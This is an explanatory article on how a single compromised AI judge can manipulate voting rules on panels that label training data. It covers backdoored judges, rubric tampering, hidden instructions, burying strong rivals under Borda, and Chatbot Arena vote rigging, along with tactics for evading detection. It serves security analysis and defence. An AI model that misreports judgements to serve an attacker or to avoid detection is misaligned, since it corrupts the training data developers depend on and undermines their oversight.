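# Strategic voting by a compromised judge on a panel of AI labelers

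## What is an AI labeler panel, and what can a compromised member do?

An AI labeler panel is a group of language models that judge another language model's outputs, together with a fixed rule that combines their judgements into one verdict. Developers train the model on these verdicts, so it learns to produce the kind of responses the panel prefers. Each verdict is an election in which the judges are the voters and the responses they compare are the candidates. This means that results from social choice theory, the mathematical study of rules for combining preferences, apply to panels. Social choice theorists have long studied voters who misreport their preferences to get a better outcome, and a judge under an attacker's control can do the same.

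### How AI feedback trains a model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses and developers train a model toward the ones people prefer. Human labeling is slow and expensive. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, replaced human harmlessness labels with labels from a model that compared pairs of responses against a written list of principles. The wider practice of using AI labels is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

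*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) describes how to train a model using AI labels. A language model writes two responses to one prompt. A judge, in this case an off-the-shelf model not trained for judging, compares them and answers "1" or "2". The researchers record the probabilities the judge assigns to the two answers, so a label can be 0.6 to 0.4. Judges tend to favour a response for its position in the prompt, so the researchers ask twice with the order reversed and average the results. They then train a reward model, a separate network that scores any response with a single number, to reproduce the labels. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy (the model the developers want to improve) toward responses that earn a high reward.

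In a shorter route, which Lee and colleagues call direct RLAIF, the judge rates each response from 1 to 10 while the policy is training. The rating, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, is the reward, with no separate reward model in between.

Both routes work well enough to be attractive. On summarization, human evaluators preferred the policy trained with AI-labeled pairs to a baseline without reinforcement learning 71% of the time. They preferred the policy trained with human feedback to the same baseline 73% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant. Lee and colleagues estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. But the policy also learns the judge's errors. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists bias, overconfidence and unfamiliar inputs among the reasons an AI judge can distort what the policy learns, and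 notes that many systems keep some human supervision for this reason.

### From one judge to a panel

When one judge does all the labeling, its biases affect every label. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *RoPoLL*, list documented biases, including favoring long answers, favoring text similar to the judge's own, and giving high scores in general. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, proposed using several smaller judges from different model families. Across three judging settings and six datasets, their panel outperformed a single large judge, showed less bias toward models from a judge's own family, and cost less than a seventh as much.

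Panels are usually small; Acharya and colleagues treat 3 to 13 judges as the normal range. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used a typical panel to grade ten models' diagnoses of 300 patients on four scales. This required more than 10,000 evaluations, too many for doctors, so the study used Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 and averaged their three scores. That panel graded finished systems and did not label training data, but the step that combines several reports into one verdict is the same in both uses.

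An honest judge, one that reports its own assessment, can still be wrong. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) cites work in which judges of harmfulness performed close to chance on inputs from red-teaming, the deliberate attempt to provoke bad output. Acharya and colleagues found that their smallest judge produced output their software could not read on up to 33% of multilingual prompts. Mistakes like these can seriously damage a label, but they are not made to serve a goal, whereas a compromised judge's reports serve the attacker's.

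### Ballots and rules

A ballot is what a judge submits on one item. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 studies, sorts judges' outputs into selections, rankings and scores, and labeler panels use a version of each. In a pairwise choice, the judge names the better of two responses, the kind of label reward models usually train on. In a ranking, the judge orders three or more responses from best to worst. In scoring, the judge gives every response a number, say from 1 to 5, which also shows how much better one response is than another. The ballots on one item form the profile, and the rule turns the profile into an outcome.

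| Rule | Ballot | How it finds the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | Choice between two | The response that more than half of the judges choose wins. |
| Plurality | Ranking | Each ballot counts only for its top response. The response with the most first places wins. |
| Borda | Ranking | With *m* responses, rank *r* earns *m* − *r* points. The highest total wins. |
| Instant runoff | Ranking | The rule removes the response with the fewest first places, moves those ballots to their next choice, and repeats until one response remains. |
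| Copeland | Ranking | The rule compares every pair of responses by majority. A win earns one point and a tie half a point, and the highest total wins. |
| Other Condorcet methods | Ranking | Like Copeland, these always pick the Condorcet winner, a response that beats each of the others head to head, if there is one. They differ in what they do when there is none. Kemeny–Young, for example, picks the ranking that disagrees least with the ballots, pair by pair. |
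| Mean | Scores | A response's result is the average of its scores. |
| Median | Scores | A response's result is the middle score once the scores are in order. |

Each rule needs a tie-break. The ranking rows mostly follow the definitions in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026), which fixes an order of priority among the responses in advance so that every profile has exactly one winner. Ties are common on a small panel, and an attacker who knows the tie-break can plan around it.

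People who build panels already use most of these rules. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) has language models rank one another's answers and combines the rankings by Borda, Copeland, instant runoff and Kemeny–Young. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) compares candidate translations pair by pair with a variant of Copeland, an idea it traces to Ramon Llull in the thirteenth century. *Synthesizing Behaviorally-Grounded Reasoning Chains* (2025) argues for Borda because it uses every position on the ballot and because swapping two neighbouring answers changes each of their totals by only one point. That argument is sound for noise, but a judge that wants to do harm can move an answer by more than one rank.

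When judges give scores, the mean and median can differ widely if one judge is far out of line. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which describes a panel that checks medical answers for harm, gives the example of four judges who score a response at about 0.1 and a fifth who scores it at 0.6. The fifth score roughly doubles the mean, but the median stays at about 0.1. The diagnosis panel's builders saw no clear advantage in the median because their three judges agreed so closely.

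### The attacker

Suppose an attacker controls exactly one judge on a panel of *n*. On each item, the attacker wants either to make a particular response win or to keep a particular response from winning. The second aim is never harder than the first, since any other winner will do. For instance, someone who wants a model to stop refusing dangerous requests needs the refusals to lose and may care little about which responses beat them.

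The worst case for the panel is an attacker with full information, who knows the voting rule, the tie-break and every other ballot. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues test strategic voting by giving a model all of this information. A program then tries every ballot the model could submit to see whether any gets a better result than the truthful ballot. With four responses there are only 24 possible rankings, so the search is trivial. A real attacker will often know the rule but have to guess the other ballots.

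The attacker controls only one ballot per item and cannot edit the responses, change the voting rule or tamper with the other judges. The ballot matters only when the judge is pivotal, meaning that its ballot changes the outcome given all the others. In a majority vote among five judges, that happens only when the other four split two against two.

### How a judge becomes compromised

The most direct evidence that someone can corrupt a judge comes from *BadJudge* (ICLR 2025), in which Tong, Wang and colleagues planted backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger in the input sets off. They sorted the attacks by how much of the judge's training data the attacker controls. In web poisoning, the attacker puts text on websites that a developer later scrapes, but doesn't control the labels. A malicious annotator supplies both the text and the labels. In weight poisoning, the attacker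 controls everything, and the victim downloads the judge from a public repository. A dishonest supplier or a saboteur inside the company would have the same control.

For the main experiment, they fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, into a judge that scores responses from 1 to 5, and poisoned 10% of its training data. They trained a second model, representing the attacker's product, to include the trigger in every response. The simplest trigger was the meaningless token "cf"; the others were a biblical prose style and an unusual sentence structure. The judge then scored the second model's responses to 80 standard prompts.

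With "cf" as the trigger, the average score rose from 1.31 to 2.33 under web poisoning, from 1.35 to 2.96 with a malicious annotator, and from 1.51 to 4.90 under weight poisoning, where 93.8% of responses got the top mark. GPT-4o-mini, an outside judge, gave the same responses about 1.6. The headline figure for web poisoning, the weakest attack, is a 20% inflation in score, but this depends on the "cf" trigger, because the other two triggers slightly lowered the score. When the attacker had full control, poisoning only 1% of the data still brought the average to nearly 4.5, and between 76% and 81% of responses got the top mark (the paper's text and appendix differ).

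Judges that choose between two responses were a harder target. Weight poisoning with the trigger "cf" raised the judge's preference for the attacker's model over a rival from 22.5% to 95%, but the style and sentence-structure triggers failed. The "cf" attack also lowered the judge's accuracy on clean comparisons from 78.75% to 53.8%, which a developer who tested the judge before use ought to notice. The scoring judge with the same trigger lost no accuracy. As a defence, Tong and colleagues averaged the poisoned judge's weights with those of another fine-tuned judge. This cut the scoring judge's rate of top marks from 93.8% to zero, but the choosing judge still preferred the attacker's model 58.8% of the time.

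All of these tests used a single judge, so the effect on a panel has to be calculated. Suppose four honest judges gave the attacker's responses 1.6, as GPT-4o-mini did, and the backdoored judge gave 4.9. The mean would rise to 2.26 and the median would stay at 1.6. The backdoored judge gives the top mark whatever the other judges do. The attacker loses nothing by this when scores are averaged, because a top mark is the most one judge can do for a response. When judges rank responses, a fixed vote can be much less effective, because the best ballot depends on which rival is close to winning.

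An attacker can tamper with a judge's rubric, the written criteria it applies, without access to the model. Al Masoud and colleagues describe an experiment by Ding and colleagues in which subtle edits to a rubric cut a judge's accuracy on harmlessness by 27.9% while its benchmark results held up. If all the judges on a panel share one rubric, though, tampering with it corrupts the whole panel rather than just one member.

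Other attacks leave every judge intact and work through the text being judged. Al Masoud and colleagues review several: four-word phrases that push scores to the maximum, stray punctuation that a judge mistakes for a correct answer, and instructions to the judge hidden inside a response. The "cf" trigger is also in the text, but it affects only a judge trained to react to it. A malicious response can fool several judges at once, whereas a compromised judge has only one vote. In an experiment that Al Masoud and colleagues cover, Maloyan and Namiot found that committees of seven dissimilar models cut the success of hidden instructions to between 10% and 19%. That is good evidence for diverse panels against malicious text, but it doesn't show what happens when one of the seven is compromised.

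### Accurate, sincere and strategic ballots

Three ballots matter once an attacker controls a judge. The accurate ballot is the one the judge would have cast if uncorrupted. The sincere ballot gives the attacker's true order of preference. A strategic ballot differs from the sincere one because that gets the attacker a better outcome.

Suppose five judges rank responses A, B, C and D, and the panel combines their rankings with a Borda count. Three honest judges rank B first and A second, and the fourth ranks A first and B second. The attacker controls the fifth judge, wants A to win, and prefers B to C or D.

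| Fifth judge's ballot | Ranking | Points for A | Points for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | B, A, C, D | 11 | 14 | B |
| Sincere | A, B, C, D | 12 | 13 | B |
| Strategic | A, C, D, B | 12 | 11 | A |

Ranking A first is not enough to make A win. The attacker must also bury B, which means ranking a strong rival lower than the attacker's true preference. The same ballot would fail under plurality, instant runoff or Copeland, because three of the five judges rank B first and B wins whatever the attacker does. Those rules can be manipulated when the judges' rankings are different, as the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies for nearly any ranking rule with three or more responses.

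A voting rule is strategyproof if no voter can ever do better by casting an insincere ballot. Such a rule removes the last row of the table, but it doesn't prevent the step from the first row to the second, where the judge has already stopped serving the panel's criteria. It may also resist manipulation by ignoring part of what the honest judges report. Whichever rule the developers pick, an attacker who knows it can work out the best ballot against it. It is an open question whether a manipulation-resistant rule is still worth having against such an attacker.

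## Why can every reasonable ranking rule be manipulated?

Suppose a panel of five judges ranks four responses by Borda count, so each ballot gives them 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. Four judges are honest and mostly favour A. An attacker controls the fifth and wants B to win.

| Honest ballot | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A, B, D, C | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, C, D | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
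| A, B, C, D | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Total from honest judges | 11 | 9 | 3 | 1 |

The outcome now depends on what the fifth judge submits.

| Fifth judge's ballot | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate: A, B, C, D | 14 | 11 | 4 | 1 | A |
| Sincere: B, A, C, D | 13 | 12 | 4 | 1 | A |
| Strategic: B, C, D, A | 11 | 12 | 5 | 2 | B |

Before the fifth judge votes, A leads B by two points. To make B win, the fifth judge must give B three more points than A, which means ranking B first and A last. Only two of the 24 possible rankings do this. If the tie-break favoured B, a two-point gap would be enough and four more rankings would work. Ranking A last is safe here because C and D are too far behind to win. Jean-Charles de Borda, the eighteenth-century mathematician the rule is named after, said it was "intended for honest men" (quoted in Procaccia, 2021, *Strategic Manipulation*).

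As in the earlier example, plurality and instant runoff would have kept A, the majority's favourite, in first place. Any Condorcet method would have done the same, because whatever the fifth judge submits, A beats B by three judges to two and beats C and D by at least four to one.

When the honest judges disagree more, each of these rules can fail too.

Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, give an example of manipulating plurality with three voters. Suppose one honest judge ranks A first, another ranks B first, and ties go to the response earlier in the alphabet. The compromised judge prefers C, then B, then A. If it votes for C, the three-way tie goes to A, its last choice, so it does better by voting for B, which then wins.

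*How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* (Berker, Conitzer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of manipulating instant runoff with thirteen judges. The compromised judge's sincere ballot is A, B, C, D. One honest judge submits D, A, B, C; three submit B, C, D, A; three submit C, D, A, B; and five submit D, C, B, A. If the compromised judge votes sincerely, the rule removes A and then C, and D, the compromised judge's last choice, beats B by nine to four. If the compromised judge ranks C first instead, the rule removes A and then B, and C beats D by seven to six.

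With three judges and three responses, no Condorcet method is strategyproof, whatever its tie-break. Suppose the judges honestly rank the responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Each response beats one rival and loses to the other, so there is no Condorcet winner, and the method must still pick a response. If it picks A, the second judge gets its last choice. By submitting C, B, A instead, that judge makes C beat both rivals by two to one, so every Condorcet method must choose C, which the judge prefers to A. If the method picks B or C instead, the judge that ranks that response last can likewise get a better result by swapping its top two choices.

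### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

In 1961 the philosopher Michael Dummett and the mathematician Robin Farquharson conjectured that every sensible voting rule can be manipulated. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved it in 1973, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved it independently in 1975.

Suppose a rule takes a complete ranking from each judge and returns exactly one response, judges may hold and submit any ranking, and at least three responses can win. Then either the rule is a dictatorship, or for some combination of rankings, a judge can get a response it prefers by misreporting its own ranking.

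A "reasonable" rule, in the sense that matters here, is one that meets these conditions and has no dictator. Each condition excludes something specific.

*One winner.* The rule must always settle on a single response, and the theorem treats the tie-break as part of the rule.

*At least three attainable outcomes.* A response is attainable if it wins on some profile. A rule that always returns the same response is strategyproof but useless. A majority vote between two fixed responses is also strategyproof, and it is quite useful for labeling pairs. Excluding one of five responses doesn't prevent manipulation, because four can still win.

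*All rankings allowed.* Some rules are strategyproof when voters' preferences follow a known pattern. The best-known pattern is single-peakedness, in which the options lie along a line and each voter likes options less the further they are from a favourite point in either direction. For example, if an odd number of judges each had an ideal response length, the rule could choose the median of those lengths. A judge that wants a longer response than the median gains nothing by asking for an even longer one, because the median doesn't change, and asking for a very short one can only make the result shorter. But an attacker's preferences need not follow any such pattern. Conitzer and Walsh point out that rejecting ballots that break the pattern merely forces some voters to misreport.

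The *no dictator* condition excludes rules under which one judge's top response wins on every profile. Dictatorship is strategyproof because the dictator gets its favourite by voting sincerely and no other ballot has any effect. On a panel, it amounts to labeling with one judge while paying to run the others. An attacker who controls that judge gets its preferred response on every item without voting strategically.

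The theorem also assumes that chance plays no part. Taking the favourite of a randomly chosen judge, for example, is strategyproof.

### Why a strategyproof rule ends up with a dictator

The proof starts with a rule that nobody can manipulate and uses two facts about such rules to show that one judge must control it.

Strong monotonicity is the more important one. It requires that if A wins and some judges then change their ballots, A still wins as long as every response that a judge ranked below A stays below A on that judge's ballot. Endriss (2023), in *Strategic Manipulation in Voting*, gives a short argument that any rule that can't be manipulated has this property. Suppose the ballots change one judge at a time, and one judge's change switches the winner from A to another response, X. If the judge's new ballot ranks A above X, a judge that truly held the new ranking would do better by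 submitting the old one. If the new ballot ranks X above A, the old one did too, because no response has moved from below A to above it. A judge that truly held the old ranking would then do better by submitting the new one. In both cases, the rule can be manipulated.

The other fact is unanimity, meaning that B can't win if every judge ranks A above B. Suppose B won on such a profile. If we move A and B to the top two places on every ballot, with A first, B still wins because nothing has moved from below B to above it. But A is attainable, so it wins on some profile, and it still wins there if we raise it to the top of every ballot. We can then reorder the rest of each ballot, without stopping A from winning, until the ballots match the rearranged profile on which B won. That profile would then have two winners, which is impossible.

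Procaccia's version of the main argument uses four judges and five responses.

| Judge | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D, E | A, D, B, C, E | A, D, B, C, E |
| 2 | B, C, D, A, E | D, A, B, C, E | D, B, C, E, A |
| 3 | C, D, A, B, E | D, A, B, C, E | D, B, C, E, A |
| 4 | D, A, B, C, E | D, A, B, C, E | D, B, C, E, A |

Unanimity rules out E in the starting profile. Suppose A wins there; if B, C or D wins instead, the same argument works for the judge that ranks the winner first. No judge moves anything from below A to above it between the starting profile and the middle one, so A still wins by strong monotonicity.

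Now judge 2 drops A to last place. All the judges still rank D above B, C and E, so the winner has to be A or D. If D won, judge 2 would have gained by burying A, as the attacker did in the Borda election. That can't happen under a strategyproof rule, so A still wins. Judges 3 and 4 then drop A to last place in turn, and A wins both times for the same reason.

At the end, A wins even though three of the four judges rank it last. Those three judges have nothing below A, so they can change their ballots in any way without breaking the condition for strong monotonicity. Judge 1 can also reorder everything below A, so A wins whenever judge 1 ranks it first. If the rule treats all responses alike, the same holds for every other response, and judge 1 is a dictator.

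This short version uses two assumptions that the theorem doesn't need. There must be at least as many responses as judges, so that each judge can have a different favourite in the starting profile. The rule must also be neutral, meaning that swapping the names of two responses swaps their results. The five-judge Borda panel with four responses fails the first requirement, and any rule that breaks ties in a fixed order fails the second. Endriss avoids both assumptions by using the Muller–Satterthwaite theorem, which states that a single-winner rule for three or more options is a dictatorship if it is strongly monotonic and every option can win.

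### Scores, ties and full rankings

Collecting scores instead of rankings doesn't avoid the problem. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, derived the result on voting from a more general one about game forms. In a game form, each player picks a move and the moves together determine an outcome, with no payoffs attached. A move can be a ranking, a set of scores, or a list of acceptable responses. Gibbard proved that if a game form doesn't involve chance, has at least three possible outcomes, and gives no player the power to force whichever outcome they like, then some player with some preferences has no dominant strategy, that is, no move that is at least as good as every other whatever the other players do.

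When scores are averaged, an attacker can always safely give its favourite the top mark, but the best mark for its second choice depends on the other ballots. Suppose three judges, one of them the attacker, score three responses from 1 to 5 and the highest total wins. The attacker prefers A, then B, then C. If the honest judges' totals are 6 for A, 9 for B and 4 for C, the attacker should give A a 5 and B a 1, so that A beats B by 11 to 10. If the honest totals are 2, 5 and 8, A can't win, and the attacker should give B a 5 and C a 1, so that B beats C by 10 to 9.

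Scores also make it harder to tell which ballot is sincere. A judge that prefers A to B to C could truthfully submit 5, 4, 1 or 5, 2, 1. Gibbard's general theorem therefore concerns whether a player has a move that is always best, not whether the player is lying.

Ties are a more serious gap, since small panels often produce them. If a developer sends tied items to a human reviewer instead of breaking ties by a fixed order, the rule returns a set of responses. Duggan and Schwartz (2000), in *Strategic manipulability without resoluteness or shared beliefs*, note that the original theorem doesn't cover such rules, and that a voter who can't predict how a tie will be broken may not know that it can manipulate the result.

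To extend the theorem, Duggan and Schwartz first had to decide when a voter prefers one set of winners to another. They count a change as a manipulation only if the voter could profit from it whatever probabilities it attached to the members of each set. In effect, either an extreme optimist, who looks only at the best member of a set, or an extreme pessimist, who looks only at the worst, must prefer the new set. Even with this demanding test, they proved that every rule for three or more options is manipulable if it meets three conditions:

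- Each option is among the winners on some profile.
- No voter's favourite is always the sole winner.
- There is no tie when all the voters submit the same ranking, or when all but one do and that one only swaps the top two.

Endriss presents a version without the last condition. If each option can win alone, then a rule that neither optimists nor pessimists can manipulate must have a weak dictator, a voter whose favourite is always among the winners. One such rule returns every response that at least one judge ranks first. No judge can gain by misreporting, but the attacker's favourite is always among the winners, and whoever breaks the ties chooses the final one. Conitzer and Walsh observe that if a program breaks ties by a fixed procedure, the rule and the procedure together form a single-winner rule, so the original theorem applies again.

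Some panels need to rank all the responses, for instance to produce several training pairs from one item. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026) assumes that a voter prefers the output ranking that disagrees with its own on the fewest pairs. It considers rules that treat all voters equally and never reverse a pair on which all voters agree. No such rule is strategyproof with five or more options and an even number of voters, or with four options and a number of voters divisible by four. A computer found the proof, and the proof assistant Isabelle checked it.

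This leaves a gap that matters because panels often have an odd number of members. Lederer used a computer search to find rules that meet every requirement for four options and three or five voters. But with four options and at least three voters, no strategyproof rule always returns the majority's ranking, even when the head-to-head majorities form a consistent order. The rules Lederer found will therefore sometimes overrule a consistent majority of honest judges.

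### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem guarantees that at least one profile allows a profitable misreport, but it doesn't give the share of profiles that do. Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011) partly addressed this in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*. They gave every voter a random ranking, then replaced one voter's ranking with another random one. The chance that this helps the voter, summed over all voters, stays above a fixed positive number however many voters there are, unless the rule is close to a dictatorship or to having only two outcomes. Unlike these random voters, honest judges reading the same responses tend to agree, and the more they agree, the less often a single ballot changes the outcome.

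The theorem guarantees only that a winning ballot exists, and a manipulator still has to find it. The search is trivial on a small panel with full information, but the theorem would hold however long the search took.

A successful manipulation may do little harm or a lot. It counts as successful if the new winner is even one place above the old one in the manipulator's order, regardless of how much the two responses differ in quality. In the Borda election, every honest judge ranked B first or second. The panel loses very little if B is nearly as good as A, but if B contains a subtle flaw that only some of the honest judges noticed, the label may teach the model to repeat it.

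Berker and colleagues measure the advantage of lying by how many extra copies of its sincere ballot a voter would need to do at least as well as by its best lie. This measure assumes nothing about how likely each profile is or how strongly voters feel. In the Borda election, one more judge with the sincere ballot B, A, C, D would tie A and B at 15 points, and a second would give B the win by 18 to 17. The lie was therefore worth two extra judges if ties go to A. Under Borda, a lie can never be worth more than the number of responses minus two, which is also two for four responses. Berker and colleagues proved that no rule that treats voters equally and lets every option win can guarantee a smaller maximum for electorates of every size. Gibbard and Satterthwaite had shown that the advantage can't always be zero, and this result shows how small its guaranteed maximum can be.

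### Does a compromised judge fit the theorem?

The voter in the theorem has a preference order over the outcomes and can submit a ballot that differs from it. The same is true of a judge whose reports serve an attacker with definite preferences among the responses. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues also distinguish the ballot from the voter's true ranking, and count a manipulation as successful only if the new winner is higher in the true ranking than the old one.

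Some judges give bad scores because they are faulty, not because they are voting strategically. In the work of Acharya and colleagues, for example, the software records a judge's unreadable output as a score of zero. A rule that removes the incentive to lie does nothing about such faults, but a rule that limits the effect of extreme ballots helps, whatever caused those ballots.

An attacker may also have simpler aims than a full ranking. If it wants B to win and doesn't care which response wins otherwise, plurality is strategyproof against it, because only first places count and ranking B first is always the best it can do. Borda remains vulnerable, because the attacker can help B by burying A. If the attacker instead wants to stop A and will accept any other winner, plurality is open to manipulation again, because the attacker has to work out which rival has the best chance and vote for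 that one. The theorem guarantees that someone with some order of preference can gain by misreporting, but not that this particular attacker can, so a developer who knows what attackers are likely to want may find a rule that is strategyproof against them.

A backdoored judge that casts a fixed vote will sometimes cast the wrong one. But when honest judges mostly agree, a compromised judge that is good at its job can predict their favourite from its own assessment and rank it last. In the Borda election, the fifth judge had to know that A was the rival to bury, and its own accurate ballot already put A first.

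The attacker usually cares about the trained model, which each label affects only as part of a large set. The theorem still applies to each item on which the attacker prefers some winners to others. On the remaining items, the compromised judge can submit its accurate ballot without hurting the attacker's goal, and doing so makes the judge harder to detect.

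## What changes when judges choose between only two responses?

Many panels only ever label pairs. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply there, and it is easy to see why majority voting is strategyproof.

Suppose an odd number of judges choose between A and B, and the attacker prefers A. If the other judges split evenly, the compromised judge's vote decides the result, and voting for A makes A win. Otherwise, its vote changes nothing. Voting for B never helps the attacker, so the compromised judge should always vote for A, and the attacker gains nothing from knowing the other ballots.

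Dasgupta and Maskin proved that majority rule is the only rule that is strategyproof and also meets five other conditions, wherever any rule can meet them all. Two of these conditions are treating all voters alike and treating all options alike. A developer who gives up equal treatment of the options can use other strategyproof rules, such as requiring four votes out of five for A to win.

### How often one vote decides

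How often the compromised judge is pivotal depends on how accurate the honest judges are. If each honest judge independently picks the better response with probability *p*, the compromised judge on a five-judge panel is pivotal with probability 6*p*²(1−*p*)², because the four honest judges can split 2–2 in six ways.

| Honest judges | Chance of an even split | *p* = 0.7 | *p* = 0.8 | *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
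| 2 | 2*p*(1−*p*) | 42% | 32% | 18% |
| 4 | 6*p*²(1−*p*)² | 26% | 15% | 5% |
| 6 | 20*p*³(1−*p*)³ | 19% | 8% | 1.5% |

When each honest judge independently picks the better response 80% of the time (*p* = 0.8), one compromised judge more than triples the error rate of a three- or five-judge panel. Five honest judges mislabel 5.8% of pairs, but if one of them always votes for the worse response, the panel mislabels 18.1%. With three judges, the error rate rises from 10.4% to 36%. A single honest judge would be wrong 20% of the time, so a three-judge panel with one compromised member is worse than a single honest judge, and a five-judge panel with one is only slightly better.

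Changing the threshold can help if the developer knows which way the attacker will push. Suppose B is a refusal, A complies with a dangerous request, and A needs four votes out of five to win. An attacker pushing A when B is better now changes the outcome only if exactly three of the four honest judges are wrong. At *p* = 0.8 that happens 2.6% of the time, down from 15%. But this rule helps an attacker who wants the model to refuse harmless requests, because that attacker can block a better A whenever exactly three honest judges vote for it, which happens 41% of the time.

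Real judges' mistakes are correlated. If the errors of two honest judges have correlation ρ, they disagree with probability 2*p*(1−*p*)(1−ρ). *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports average correlations of 0.21 in a bank of ten judges and 0.56 among frontier judges, which would cut the 32% disagreement rate in the table to 25% and 14%.

With four honest judges, the effect of shared errors depends on which judges share them. If the four are two pairs of near-identical models, they split 2–2 whenever the pairs disagree. At *p* = 0.8, that happens 32% of the time, about twice the rate for independent judges. If all four tend to fail on the same items, even splits usually become rarer, but the panel then mislabels those items even without an attacker.

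### From pairs to a ranking

Majority voting is strategyproof on a single pair because there are only two possible outcomes. But developers often combine results across pairs, for example to find the best of several responses or to rank models. The attacker then cares about the final result, so its best vote on one pair can depend on what happens in the others.

The three ballots from the previous section (A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B) form a majority cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Suppose the third judge is compromised, and the panel runs a knockout in which the winner of the first comparison meets the remaining response.

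| First comparison | Winner if the third judge votes sincerely | Best result the third judge can get |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | C | C |
| B against C | A | A |
| A against C | B | A |

When every judge votes sincerely, the response that sits out the first round always wins, so whoever sets the order picks the winner. In the last row, C beats A and then loses to B, the attacker's last choice. The compromised judge does better by voting for A over its own favourite, C, because A then beats B.

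Such cycles can arise even with one judge. *ELSPR* (2025) notes that even GPT-4 often has circular preferences, and that earlier researchers had limited success when they tried to prevent this with six prompt templates.

Leaderboards usually combine pairwise votes with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor *i* a score θ*ᵢ* and sets the probability that *i* beats *j* at 1/(1 + e^−(θ*ᵢ* − θ*ⱼ*)). Software finds the scores that best fit all the votes at once. Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the same kind of formula but update after each game. Developers also commonly train reward models with the Bradley–Terry formula, using the reward as the score.

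Because the software fits all the scores together, a vote between B and C can change where A ranks. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) traces this to a known result that fitting the model to many people's choices amounts to a Borda count. An attacker can therefore bury a rival, as in a Borda count.

Suppose the judges in the previous section's five-judge Borda election vote on all six pairs of responses instead of ranking the four, and the developer adds up each response's wins. The totals are the same as the Borda scores, and Bradley–Terry scores put the responses in the same order when every pair gets the same number of votes. If the compromised judge votes sincerely, A has 13 wins and B has 12. If it switches its votes to C over A and D over A, A falls to 11 and B, the response the attacker wants to win, comes first. Neither of those pairs includes B.

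A still beats every rival head to head, so a developer who takes the majority verdict on each pair before counting wins would still put A first. Pooling the individual votes instead loses the protection that majority voting gives on each pair. Taking majorities first doesn't make the ranking strategyproof, as the knockout shows, but it lets the compromised judge affect only the pairs on which its vote is pivotal.

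### Vote rigging on Chatbot Arena

The best-studied attacks on pairwise votes target Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for language models. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one. The voters are people, or possibly bots, rather than a panel of judges. Each comparison gets only one vote, so other voters can't outvote an attacker on it. An attacker can also skip comparisons and open new accounts.

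Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) showed in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* how to promote a chosen model in two steps. The attacker first works out which model wrote each answer. Asking "Who are you?" usually works, but Chatbot Arena discards votes when an answer names its model. The researchers instead collected 50 answers per model to the same prompt and trained a simple classifier on the words used. With well-chosen prompts, it identified most target models more than 95% of the time. Collecting the data for 200 prompts cost at most $440. The attacker then votes for the target whenever it appears and otherwise abstains.

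Researchers simulated the attack on about 1.7 million past votes. Raising the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes, and raising the last of 129 models by four places took 381. Because the target model seldom appears, the attacker had to enter about 206,000 prompts in the first case and 24,000 in the second. Chatbot Arena's developers, who worked with the researchers, knew of no real attempt to manipulate the leaderboard.

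The researchers considered logins, rate limits, CAPTCHAs and a ban on repeated prompts, mainly as ways to make each vote or account more expensive. They also tested two ways to detect attackers. The first compares a user's votes with the usual pattern, which catches an attacker who votes at random when the target is absent, but not one who follows the public leaderboard on those comparisons. The second adds random noise to the published ratings, so that an attacker who copies them stands out. More noise catches more attackers but makes the published ranking less accurate.

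Voting only when the target model appears is inefficient, because it appears in only about 1% of comparisons. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) had the attacker identify both models and cast whichever vote most helped the target, even when the target wasn't one of them. In simulations where the attacker knew the models' identities and added 20,000 votes, this raised target models by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only on comparisons that included the target. In a test where the target never appeared, it still rose five or six places.

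The defences helped only partly. Suspending users who kept abstaining removed 80% of the simpler attack's gain. Discarding votes that went against past win rates still let the stronger attack gain six or seven places. An attacker could also make about 20% of its votes look normal, which cut the detection rate to 20% and reduced its gain by less than 15%.

In 2026, Fleisig and colleagues found a simpler strategy that doesn't require recalculating scores. The attacker votes for the target when it appears and for the weaker model when it doesn't. The second kind of vote is burying applied to pairs, because it pulls down a stronger competitor. On a dataset of about 100,000 votes on 55 models, adding up to 10,000 strategic votes raised targets by as many as 15 places and put 15 different targets in the top five. Recalculating scores to choose each vote raised targets by up to 20 places. As a defense,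 they suggest giving more weight to wins by strong models, but they tested this only against attackers who add decoy models to the leaderboard, not against strategic votes. In that test, the defense cut the largest gain from 15 places to 8 but slightly raised the average gain.

### How many corrupted votes a ranking survives

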